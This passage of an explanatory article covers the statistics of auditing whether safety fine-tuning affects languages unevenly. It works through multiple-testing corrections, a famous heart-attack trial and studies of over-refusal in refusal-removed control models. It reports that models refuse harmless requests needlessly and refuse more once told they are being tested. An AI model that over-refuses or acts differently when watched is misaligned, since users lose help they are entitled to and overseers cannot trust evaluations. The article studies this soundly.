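# Detecting uneven effects of safety fine-tuning across languages, dialects and user populations

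## What an uneven effect is, and how many comparisons create false ones

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Before release, developers usually train them further to answer questions helpfully and decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A *safety update* is any change to a model's training meant to alter how it handles harmful or sensitive requests. The main kind is *safety fine-tuning*, a round of extra training for a model that can already write fluently. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In another, Constitutional AI, a written list of principles replaces much of the human rating.

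Safety fine-tuning can affect some users differently from others. Most of the research behind it concerns English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications and found about ten times as much work on English as on Mandarin Chinese, the next most studied language. It also examined the documentation of leading models and found that twenty had broad multilingual support, but only five sets of documents reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. So an update might teach a model to refuse a request in English while the same request still succeeds in Bengali, or it might make the model refuse harmless questions in one dialect. To detect such differences, an auditor has to report results separately by *group*, meaning the users or prompts that share a language, a dialect or a personal characteristic.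 But an auditor who compares enough groups will find some differences that are only noise.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

An audit has to measure two outcomes. *Harmful compliance* is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, and *over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses or evades. An audit that measured only harmful compliance would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything, even though that model would be useless.

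An auditor can infer very little about a model's over-refusal rate from its harmful compliance rate. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found a correlation of −0.032, which is practically none. On one set of test prompts, Llama-3-8B produced unsafe content for 0.30% of the harmful requests and refused 11.12% of the harmless ones. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the rates were 29.71% and 0.26%. Airavata, a model built for India, did badly on both, at 11.70% and 40.70%.

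A model can respond safely to a harmful prompt without refusing, for example by giving general advice, so the rate of harmful compliance can't be found by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same answers for both harmfulness and compliance. In a small Llama model, harmfulness fell over five rounds of fine-tuning while compliance rose overall. An auditor with only the compliance scores would have concluded that the model was getting more dangerous.

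### Static gaps and uneven effects

A *static gap* is a difference between two groups under one version of a model. Some older models had very large gaps. Yong and colleagues reproduce harmlessness scores for Vicuna, a 2023 model, of 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. The average over ten languages was 69.3, which largely hides this gap. The scores show that the model was worse for Bengali speakers, but they cannot show whether any particular update made it worse for them, because they describe a single version.

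An *uneven effect* is a difference between groups in how much an update changed an outcome. To measure it an auditor needs four rates. Here is an invented example for harmful compliance:

| | Before the update | After the update | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: Bengali | 18% | 16% | −2 |
| Group B: English | 10% | 4% | −6 |
| Gap, A minus B (points) | 8 | 12 | +4 |

The uneven effect is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

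uneven effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

For the table, this gives (16 − 18) − (4 − 10) = −2 + 6 = +4 percentage points. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. The update made the model safer in both languages, but the improvement was 4 points smaller for Bengali speakers, so the gap between the languages widened by 4 points.

A gap can exist without an uneven effect. If the Bengali rate had fallen from 18% to 12%, both languages would have improved by 6 points and the uneven effect would be zero, but Bengali speakers would still face three times the English rate. Conversely, if the Bengali rate had fallen from 18% to 6% and the English rate from 10% to 6%, the uneven effect would be −8 points, but an auditor who tested only the new model would find no gap.

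Something close to that last case has appeared in real data. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in English and five Indian languages. It changed the prompt rather than the training, adding a statement that the model was taking part in a scored safety test. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, which closed the gap between them. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 4.5 points in the Indian languages and 1.1 in English, an uneven effect of 3.4 points that disadvantaged Indian-language users.

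Whether an effect is uneven depends on the scale used to measure it. A fall from 18% to 12% and a fall from 10% to 4% are equal in percentage points, but the first removes a third of the harmful answers and the second removes 60%. Rates already near 0% or 100% also have little room to move further. Gemma-3-27B, one of the models Garg and colleagues tested, already refused over 91% of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada without the note, so its refusal rate in those languages could not rise by more than 9 percentage points. Percentage points are the easiest scale to read because they convert directly into numbers of affected requests, but an auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results.

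### Standard error, p-value and interval

Every rate in such a table comes from a limited set of prompts, and another set would have given a somewhat different rate. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n for a rate p measured on n independent prompts. If the Bengali rate of 18% rests on 500 prompts, its standard error is 1.7 points. The standard error of the uneven effect is the square root of the sum of the four rates' squared standard errors. With 500 prompts per rate, it is 2.9 points, which is not much smaller than the effect of 4 points.

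A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from −1.6 to +9.6 points. If auditors repeatedly computed such intervals from valid data, 95% of them would contain the true value. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as this one if the true uneven effect were zero (the *null hypothesis*) and every other assumption of the calculation held. Here it is 0.16. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when its p-value is at most 0.05. A test of whether an uneven effect is zero is called an *interaction test*, and it needs far more data than a test of the change in one group.

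*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misinterpretations, two of which are especially important here. One is to wrongly read a p-value of 0.16 as a 16% chance that the update was even-handed. The other is to wrongly conclude from a p-value above 0.05 that there was no uneven effect. The interval in the example reaches 9.6 points, which would be a serious matter for Bengali speakers, and reporting the interval makes that possibility visible. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies of how readers interpret statistics, reports that readers drew fewer mistaken conclusions from estimates with intervals than from significance tests.

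The calculation above treats the four sets of prompts as unrelated, but they seldom are. Auditors usually give the old and new models the same prompts, often in translation. Miller recommends subtracting the scores prompt by prompt and computing the standard error from those differences. This standard error is smaller when both models tend to fail on the same prompts. Translation instead raises the standard error of an average over several languages, because ten versions of one question carry less information than ten different questions. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points after accounting for the shared questions and 0.86 without doing so.

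### How false differences multiply

A *false positive* is a reported difference that is due to chance. If an update affects two groups equally, a test at the 5% level will still show a difference 5% of the time. That risk is tolerable for one test, but the textbook passage *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction* shows how it grows with twenty. Each test has a 0.95 chance of showing no difference, so the chance that twenty independent tests all show none is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive, and the average number of false positives is one.

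Audits quickly reach twenty tests. An audit that compares nine languages with English on four types of harm makes 36 comparisons. Each comparison needs one test for harmful compliance and another for over-refusal on harmless prompts about the same topics, which makes 72 tests, or 144 if the developer has updated both a large and a small model. Even with no uneven effect anywhere, the auditor should expect about seven significant results. Comparing every language with every other would give 45 pairs instead of nine, and so 720 tests and about 36 false positives. Garg and colleagues' modest-sized study had 24 combinations of model and language for harmful prompts and another 24 for harmless ones.

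Real tests are rarely independent, so the chance of at least one false positive is a little lower than independence would imply. If the English prompts give an unusually low rate, for example, every comparison with English shifts together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models that answered the same questions. If the six pairwise comparisons were independent, they would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. In the simulation they did so 19% of the time, which is still almost four times the nominal rate. Among six real models, 5 of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction and 3 after.

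### Two promises about error

To keep false positives in check an auditor first fixes a *family of comparisons*, the set of tests over which the promise is to hold, and then decides what to promise. The *familywise error rate* is the probability of making at least one false positive anywhere in the family. The *false discovery rate*, which Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced as an alternative, is the expected share of false positives among the results that the auditor reports as differences. (If there are no such results, the share counts as zero.)

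Suppose an audit flags 40 combinations of language and harm type, and 2 of them are flukes. The audit fails by the familywise standard because it contains an error, but it does well by the false discovery standard because 95% of its flags are real. When no group differs at all, the familywise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal, because any flag is false and the false share is 100%. In every other situation the false discovery rate is equal or lower, so a procedure that controls only this rate can detect more real differences.

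Three procedures are common. The table applies them to invented p-values for the uneven effect of one update in five languages, each compared with English. Both error rates are capped at 5%. Without correction, four of the five comparisons would count as significant.

| Language | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
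| Bengali | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Tamil | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Arabic | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Korean | 0.210 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Languages flagged | | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The *Bonferroni* procedure divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here five, so a p-value must be 0.01 or lower to pass. Only Swahili passes. The procedure keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 0.05, because that chance cannot be greater than the sum of the separate chances (five times 0.01), however the tests are related.

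*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's correction with less strict limits. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Swahili and Bengali pass. Tamil fails because its p-value of 0.024 is above 0.0167, so Arabic and Korean are not flagged either. Relaxing the limit at each step preserves the guarantee. To see why, suppose the update had no uneven effect in three of the five languages. Only two effects are real, so the first mistake must come at the third step or earlier, when the limit is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three null p-values falls below 0.05/3 is at most 0.05. Holm's procedure flags everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so there is little reason to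 prefer Bonferroni's for a list like this.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure controls the false discovery rate, and it starts from the largest p-value. The limit for the smallest p-value is 1/5 of 0.05, for the next 2/5 of 0.05, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its own limit and flags it together with all the smaller ones. Korean and Arabic fail (Arabic's p-value is 0.045 and its limit is 0.040) and Tamil passes, so the procedure flags Tamil, Bengali and Swahili. It would have flagged Bengali even with a p-value of 0.022, above Bengali's limit of 0.020, because Tamil passed. The limits are based on the share of flags expected to be false. Five tests with a cut-off at 0.024 yield at most 5 × 0.024 = 0.12 false positives on average, which is 4% of the three flags. A cut-off at 0.045 would give 0.225 for four flags, or 5.6%, which exceeds the 5% allowed. Benjamini and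 Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent tests, and *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to tests with a certain kind of positive dependence.

The choice of correction can change a study's conclusions. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, which included 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. Nine had p-values below 0.05. Under Bonferroni's procedure, only three of them remain significant, for allergic reactions and bleeding. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, a fourth also does, the reduction in deaths.

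### Choosing the family and the promise

All these limits depend on how many tests the auditor counts. Swahili's 0.004 passes easily in a family of five tests, but in a family of 24, Bonferroni's limit would be 0.0021 and Swahili would fail. An auditor may therefore be tempted to count fewer tests, and practice varies. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, corrected its word-by-word tests within each comparison but made no joint correction over its nine subject areas, its models and its measures. It therefore treated patterns across subject areas as descriptive only, which seems honest but limits what it can conclude. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) corrected over all 28 pairs of the systems it tested, including pairs it did not display, so that the size of the family would not depend on which systems performed best. Chandrahas (2026),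 in *evalci*, also argues for counting every comparison made, whether or not it appears in the final table. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), its guidance for drug trials, the US medicines regulator, the FDA, asks sponsors to specify the planned analyses and the correction in advance, and names subgroups of patients as one source of the problem.

As for which promise to make, a decision to release an update generally calls for the familywise one. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) holds that correction is required in confirmatory studies when several tests feed a single conclusion and decision. If the developer's rule is to hold the update back whenever any language shows a significantly worse effect, one fluke among 144 tests is enough to stop a good update, and Holm's procedure caps the chance of that. Screening is different. An auditor who wants a list of languages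 to examine more closely can live with a few false leads, because the follow-up will expose them, and would lose more by missing real ones. Benjamini and Hochberg had such uses in mind, and they named separate recommendations for many subgroups as another. (Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates for single groups toward the average of all groups, is a different answer to the same problem.)

Familywise error control, borrowed from medicine, is an awkward fit for safety audits, though. The false positive that regulators fear in a drug trial is a nonexistent benefit, whereas in a safety audit it is a nonexistent harm. A strict correction therefore protects the developer from false alarms but makes it easier to overlook a group that the update hurt. No procedure in the table flags Korean, which has a p-value of 0.210, but this does not show that Korean speakers were unharmed. To claim that, the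 developer would need a confidence interval for Korean narrow enough to exclude any harm that matters.

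## A heart-attack trial split by star sign: testing for an interaction

Doctors were looking for uneven effects long before anyone audited a language model, because a drug that helps patients on average may help some of them less, or harm them. But searching for these exceptions can turn up false ones. Researchers on ISIS-2, a trial of heart-attack treatments, produced a false exception on purpose, and it has become the best-known warning about such searches.

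*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reports a trial of 17,187 patients with a suspected heart attack at 417 hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a clot-dissolving drug or a dummy infusion and, separately, to a month of daily aspirin or dummy tablets. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients in the aspirin group had died of vascular causes (9.4%), against 1,016 of the 8,600 in the placebo group (11.8%). Aspirin reduced the odds of vascular death (the number who died divided by the number who did not) by 23%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The effect is more than five standard errors from zero, which rules out chance for practical purposes.

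The researchers then split the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed to raise the odds of death by 9% (standard error 13) among those born under Gemini or Libra, but it cut them by 28% (standard error 5) among everyone else. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, explains that the researchers calculated the effect of aspirin under each of the twelve signs, then merged the signs where it looked least promising. The merged group had 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without. At the other extreme, aspirin appeared to halve mortality among Capricorns.

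Chance alone would produce about this much spread. If the standard error is 4 points for the whole trial, it is about 14 points for a single sign with a twelfth of the patients (4 × √12). Among twelve such estimates, the highest and lowest lie on average 1.6 standard errors from the centre. So even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, we would expect the worst sign to show no benefit and the best a reduction of about 46%.

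### Significant in one group, not in the other

Aspirin had a highly significant benefit under ten star signs and no visible benefit under the other two. Neither p-value measures the difference between the two groups, so it is a mistake to infer a difference because one result is significant and the other is not. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this mistake in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, and later wrote a paper about it with Hal Stern. Their example has estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the estimate of 25 is significant, but the difference between the two is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is well within the range of chance.

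*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) describes pooled trials in which hormone replacement therapy reduced fractures by 33% in younger women (p = 0.03) and by 12% in women of 60 or over (p = 0.22). A test of the difference between the two effects gives p = 0.2, so these results don't establish that only the younger women benefit.

The invented audit in the previous section could be misread in the same way. With 500 prompts per rate, the fall in harmful compliance in English has a p-value below 0.001, and the smaller fall in Bengali has a p-value of 0.40. But the p-value for the difference between the two effects is 0.16, so these results don't show that the update worked in English but not in Bengali.

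Separate subgroup tests very often suggest a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose a trial has 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a drug's overall effect, and the effect is identical in men and women, who each make up half of the patients. The test in each sex uses half the data, so it has only about a 50% chance of a significant result. The drug will therefore appear to work in exactly one sex in about half of such trials. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials with no true difference between subgroups. Separate tests in each subgroup wrongly suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of these trials, depending on whether the treatment worked overall. Interaction tests did so in 5%, the expected rate.

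### The interaction test, and how the search spoils it

The interaction test takes the effects d1 and d2 in two separate groups, with standard errors s1 and s2, and divides their difference by its standard error:

z = (d1 − d2) / √(s1² + s2²)

If the true effects are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 5% of the time. For the star signs, z = (9 − (−28)) / √(13² + 5²) = 37 / 13.9, or about 2.7, and the p-value is 0.008.

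So the correct test also indicates that aspirin works differently for Geminis and Libras. The arithmetic is right, but a p-value of 0.008 describes how often chance would produce a gap this large between two groups fixed in advance, and the researchers chose these two signs because their results looked bad. Twelve signs make 66 possible pairs, so the p-value should be multiplied by 66, which is equivalent to Bonferroni's correction. The result is about 0.5, too large to be evidence of a difference.

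The pairs overlap, so a factor of 66 is somewhat too strict for a search through pairs. But it is also too lenient, because the researchers could have merged a different number of signs. If they had been willing to single out the worst one, two or three, they would have had 298 possible groups to choose from. The result also depends slightly on the scale. Altman and Bland compare the logarithms of odds ratios, which here gives a z of about 3 and a p-value of about 0.003. Corrected for 66 pairs, the p-value is still about 0.2.

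Nobody believes in an astrological effect of aspirin, so this false positive was easy to spot. Two other splits in the same trial were about as uneven but much more plausible. Aspirin seemed not to help diabetics or patients who had already had a heart attack. The ISIS-2 researchers rejected both findings. Results from another trial had suggested the opposite for diabetics. Among patients with an earlier heart attack, aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks (38 of 1,454 patients, against 66 of 1,483), so it is hard to believe that it did nothing for their survival. An auditor who finds a poor result in Swahili can think of a reason for it, such as a shortage of Swahili training data, but a reason proposed after seeing the result is much weaker support than one proposed beforehand.

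### Differences in size and differences in sign

An interaction is *quantitative* if an effect differs in size between groups, and *qualitative*, or *crossover*, if it reverses direction. Doctors would give aspirin to two groups of patients if it cut deaths by 15% in one and 30% in the other, but they would withhold it from a group in which it raised deaths. In the invented audit, the interaction is at most quantitative, because the update reduced harmful compliance in both languages. It would be qualitative if the update made the model safer in English and more dangerous in Bengali. A reversal appears whether the auditor measures the change in percentage points or ratios, but a difference in size may appear on only one of those scales.

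Gail and Simon (1985), in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*, devised a test for reversals. Its null hypothesis is that no two groups have true effects in opposite directions. The analyst divides each group's estimated effect by its standard error, squares the result, and sums the squares separately for positive and negative effects. The test statistic, Q, is the smaller of the two sums, so it is large only when there is strong evidence of effects in both directions.

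In ISIS-2 the harmful side consists of Geminis and Libras alone, so Q is (9/13)², or 0.48. The formula in *The FREQ Procedure*, from the statistics software company SAS, gives a p-value of about 0.24. Even without correcting for the search, the trial therefore contains no real evidence that aspirin harmed anyone because of a birth date. With two groups, the test reaches the 5% level only if both effects are at least 1.645 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. With more groups, Q has to be larger still. The test would therefore usually miss an update that did moderate harm in one small group, so an auditor worried about one language should also look directly at the change in that language and its confidence interval.

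### Why interactions need so much data

Suppose we score N answers, with N/4 from each of the old and new models in each of two languages, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single answer's score. The average change over both languages compares two averages of N/2 answers each, so its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)), or 2σ/√N. The uneven effect combines four averages of N/4 answers each, so its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)), or 4σ/√N, which is twice as large.

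Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the auditor needs four times as many answers to measure the uneven effect as precisely as the average change. That is enough if the two are the same size. If the uneven effect is half as large, its standard error must also be halved, which quadruples the sample again, to sixteen times the original. In general, an uneven effect r times the size of the average change needs 4/r² times the sample. When r is below a fifth, the factor is over 100.

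In the invented audit, the average change and the uneven effect were both 4 points, with standard errors of 1.4 and 2.9. If those are the true effects, the audit has 80% power to detect the average change but only 29% power to detect the uneven effect. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) reports the same 29% for an interaction as large as the average effect. The table shows what it would take to reach 80% power for three possible sets of true effects.

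| Change in Bengali | Change in English | Uneven effect (points) | Sample, relative to the average change | Prompts per rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5 | 2 | 16 times | 8,000 |
| −2 | −6 | 4 | 4 times | 2,000 |
| 0 | −8 | 8 | the same | 500 |

A small audit can miss uneven effects, and it also tends to overestimate the ones it detects. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, calculates that a study with 80% power for the average effect has 10% power for an interaction half its size. The interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large, because smaller estimates would not have been significant. With 500 prompts per rate, a true uneven effect of 2 points that reached significance would typically be published as about 7 points.

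As Gelman stresses in a longer explanation of the rule (2023), the factor of sixteen depends on the effect varying moderately around its average, as when a drug's effect is 15 in one group and 25 in another. That seems reasonable for many medical treatments, but safety updates may be different. If a model learns to refuse in English and the refusals don't carry over to Bengali at all, the audit is in the last row of the table and needs no extra data, so the worst failures of this kind are also the easiest to detect. An auditor can also write more prompts in a neglected language, whereas the ISIS-2 researchers couldn't choose their patients' star signs.

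### How medicine judges a claim about one group

Searching through many subgroups can turn up a small p-value, so medical researchers also consider where a subgroup claim came from. In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020), Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues collected 36 criteria from earlier literature, and a panel of experts reduced them to a short questionnaire called ICEMAN. The version for single trials has five core questions. The table answers them for the star signs and for a much more serious claim, a worked example from the group's manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020). Tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, cut injured patients' risk of bleeding to death by 32% when they got it within an hour, and by 21% between one and three hours. After three hours, it seemed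 to raise the risk by 44%.

| Question | Aspirin and star signs | Tranexamic acid and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction? | No | Yes, by their own account |
| Did earlier evidence support it? | No | Hardly, only expert opinion |
| What is the interaction p-value? | 0.008 | Below 0.0001 |
| How many characteristics did they test? | Many | Four |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points? | No | Yes, the protocol fixed them |
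| Overall credibility | Low at best | Moderate |

The manual sets p-value thresholds at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, so the star-sign result scores fairly well on the third question and fails because of the others. By design, the p-value counts no more than any other item. A rating of "moderate" means roughly a 50% to 75% chance that the difference is real, and the manual then recommends separate estimates for each group, with a note of the remaining uncertainty. For claims of low or very low credibility, it recommends using the overall estimate for everyone. The developers admit that the thresholds are arbitrary. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to check the ratings against later findings, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup claims.

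Four of the five questions apply almost unchanged to audits of language models. The exception is the question about cut-off points, which matters for age or income but hardly for languages. The most effective way for an auditor to make a claim credible is to name the groups and the expected direction of the effect before the data exist.

### Do strict rules hide harm to small groups?

One may object that this caution protects the majority. The smaller a group, the noisier its estimate, and the less likely an interaction test is to detect real harm to its members. If the overall estimate is then used for every group, an update that helps users on average but harms Kannada speakers is recorded as an improvement for them too. Even Peto, a strong sceptic of subgroup analyses, concedes that the standard ones are so insensitive that they may well miss important differences. ICEMAN does not help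 here, because its developers designed it for claims that a difference exists and say that claims of no difference would need other criteria.

The usual reply is that false claims of a difference hurt small groups too. In 1978 a trial of aspirin after minor strokes appeared to show that it protected men but not women. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the FDA approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998. Later studies failed to reproduce the difference, so an unreliable result had restricted women's access to a useful drug for two decades. The ISIS-2 researchers estimated that giving the clot-dissolving drug to patients it cannot help might cause one or two deaths per thousand, while withholding both drugs from patients they could help might lead to about fifty.

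I find the reply convincing only where a flag leads straight to different treatment.

If a developer responded to a poor score in Kannada by switching off a feature for Kannada speakers, a score that was poor only by chance would harm them much as the 1978 trial harmed women. If the score only prompts the auditor to collect another thousand Kannada prompts, the more lenient standard for screening is enough. Better estimates can also ease the conflict. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used simulated trials to compare raw subgroup results with estimates pulled toward the overall effect. The adjusted estimates had smaller errors and were more efficient at identifying a subgroup in which the treatment did not work.

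## Models with and without safety training, compared in six languages

An interaction test needs results from before and after an update, but developers rarely publish the earlier version. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) instead compared four released models with versions of them that no longer refuse. They concluded that safety training reduces helpfulness more for non-English users than for English users, but their measurements support this for only two of the four models.

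### Why one finished model is not enough

Suppose a safety-trained model answers 80% of harmless questions well in English and 60% in Thai. These scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the training caused the gap. If the model scored 85% in English and 65% in Thai before the training, it was already weaker in Thai, and the training lowered both scores by 5 points. If it scored 85% in both languages, the training lowered the English score by 5 points and the Thai score by 25.

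A *control model* supplies the missing figures. Ideally it matches the finished model in everything except the safety training, so that weak Thai lowers both models' scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A model straight from its first round of training is a poor control because it often can't hold a coherent conversation. Some developers have trained models purely to be helpful, but they keep them private. Yoon and colleagues therefore used public versions of the four models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B) with the refusal behaviour removed. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and all are open-weight. Outsiders cannot make such a control for a closed model.

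A model with its refusal behaviour removed only approximates one without safety training. Safety training may also change the tone and detail of answers, and the removal may work better in some languages than in others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested a small Llama model without its refusal behaviour and found that it complied with 75% of harmful requests in English but only 26% in German. The ordinary version complied with under 1% in both languages, so a comparison with this control would make safety training seem to achieve far less in German.

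Harmful compliance varied less across the six languages in the controls that Yoon and colleagues used, by about 7 points or less for each model. However, the Llama control complied with only 30% to 35% of harmful requests, compared with 82% to 85% for the Gemma control. The Llama control had apparently kept much of its tendency to refuse, so comparisons with it probably understate the effects of Llama's safety training.

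### Safety Cost and Safety Gain

Yoon and colleagues used three over-refusal benchmarks, which are standard sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. Harmful requests are unsuitable for scoring helpfulness because a helpful answer would itself be harmful, and ordinary requests rarely trigger any safety behaviour. XSTest includes questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench covers a wider range of sensitive topics, and OR-Bench-Hard contains its most borderline cases. The researchers drew 100 prompts from each benchmark and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. This gave 300 prompts in each of the six languages and 7,200 pairs of answers across four models.

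GPT-5-mini then compared the two answers in each pair, once in each order, and chose the more helpful one or declared a tie. Three native speakers, one each of English, Korean and Chinese, checked about 100 pairs each. When a speaker and GPT-5-mini both chose a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time, though automated judges can still make errors that differ by language.

The *Safety Cost* in a language is the rate at which the control model wins:

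Cost(L) = P(the control's answer beats the safety-trained model's answer in language L)

The name is a little misleading, because a cost of 50% means that neither model was more helpful. Below 50%, the safety-trained model was the more helpful one. The *Marginal Safety Cost* compares a language with English:

MSC(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English)

The marginal cost is half of a difference in differences. In Thai, the Gemma control won 38.6% of the comparisons and the safety-trained model won 61.4%, a difference of −22.8 points. In English, the control won 17.5% and the safety-trained model won 82.5%, a difference of −65.0 points. Subtracting the English difference from the Thai one gives 42.2 points, which is twice the marginal cost of 21.1 because every win for one model is a loss for the other.

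The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions have in common, but it relies on the assumption that removing the refusals did no more incidental damage in one language than in another. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains the corresponding assumption in economics, that both groups would have changed equally without the treatment.

The *Safety Gain* is the control's harmful compliance minus the safety-trained model's. An auditor needs to know the gain as well as the side effects of safety training, because small side effects in a language may only mean that the training hardly worked there.

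### Twenty gaps and their margin of error

The table gives each model's Safety Cost in English, averaged over the three benchmarks, and then the marginal cost in the other languages.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in English (%) | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese (points) | −6.0 | +5.6 | +16.1 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +1.8 | +11.6 | +20.1 | −10.4 |
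| Arabic | +4.6 | +12.9 | +19.3 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +3.8 | +12.2 | +20.1 | −13.6 |
| Thai | −1.2 | +12.5 | +21.1 | −12.4 |
| Average gap | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

The paper's summary states that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost. The table shows this for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, but Llama has no overall gap, and for Qwen3 the cost is higher for English users. Even for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, every cost is below 50%, so the safety-trained model was more helpful than its control in all six languages, though it was the better one less often outside English.

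With 300 prompts per language and win rates near 50%, the usual standard-error formula gives each gap a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points. Thirteen of the 20 gaps exceed this margin: all five for Gemma-3, and all but the Chinese gap for both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The four Qwen3 gaps that exceed the margin favour non-English users.

After Holm's correction for all 20 comparisons, 12 of the 13 significant gaps remain significant, all except Vietnamese on Qwen3. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the pattern. But the 12 gaps are not independent, because each model's five gaps are calculated from the same English result.

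A detailed table adds French and Ukrainian and separates the three benchmarks, giving 84 gaps with English, each with a margin of about ±14 points. The French results make one of the paper's explanations less convincing. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training works comparatively well in Thai because Llama officially supports the language. Llama also officially supports French, but the French gap averages +10.3 points across the benchmarks.

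The margin of ±8 could be too wide or too narrow. Miller notes that the simple formula overstates the error when scores can fall between 0 and 1, as they do here after a tie. Comparing translations of the same prompt pair by pair could narrow the margin further. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the error here were 40% too small, the margin would be about ±13. Gemma-3's five gaps and one or two of Qwen3's would still exceed it.

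### Did removing the refusals create the gaps?

Prompt sampling is one source of error, and damage to the control models is another. If removing refusals made a control model worse at English but not at Thai, the control would lose more often in English, and Thai would appear to have a higher Safety Cost than English.

Yoon and colleagues looked for such damage with a general test of multilingual ability. Gemma-3's control scored lower than the safety-trained model by 2.5 points in English and by 3.0 to 4.8 points in the other five languages. This damage would reduce the measured penalty from safety training outside English, so it can't explain why the penalty was higher there. The Qwen2.5 results are less reassuring, because its control lost 2.5 points in English but only 0.3 to 1.4 elsewhere.

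A second check used the same pairwise comparison on 300 ordinary instructions with no sensitive content. If the removal had generally favoured one language, the gaps should also appear on these instructions. Qwen2.5's average gap fell from 10.9 points on sensitive instructions to −0.1 on ordinary ones, which suggests that the damage in English contributed little to the gap. Chinese was an exception, with a slightly larger gap on ordinary instructions (7.1 points) than on sensitive ones (5.6). Gemma-3's average gap fell from 19.3 points to 6.2. Roughly a third of its gap is therefore not specific to sensitive prompts, and the remaining 13 points are a better estimate of what its safety behaviour contributes.

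### The double penalty

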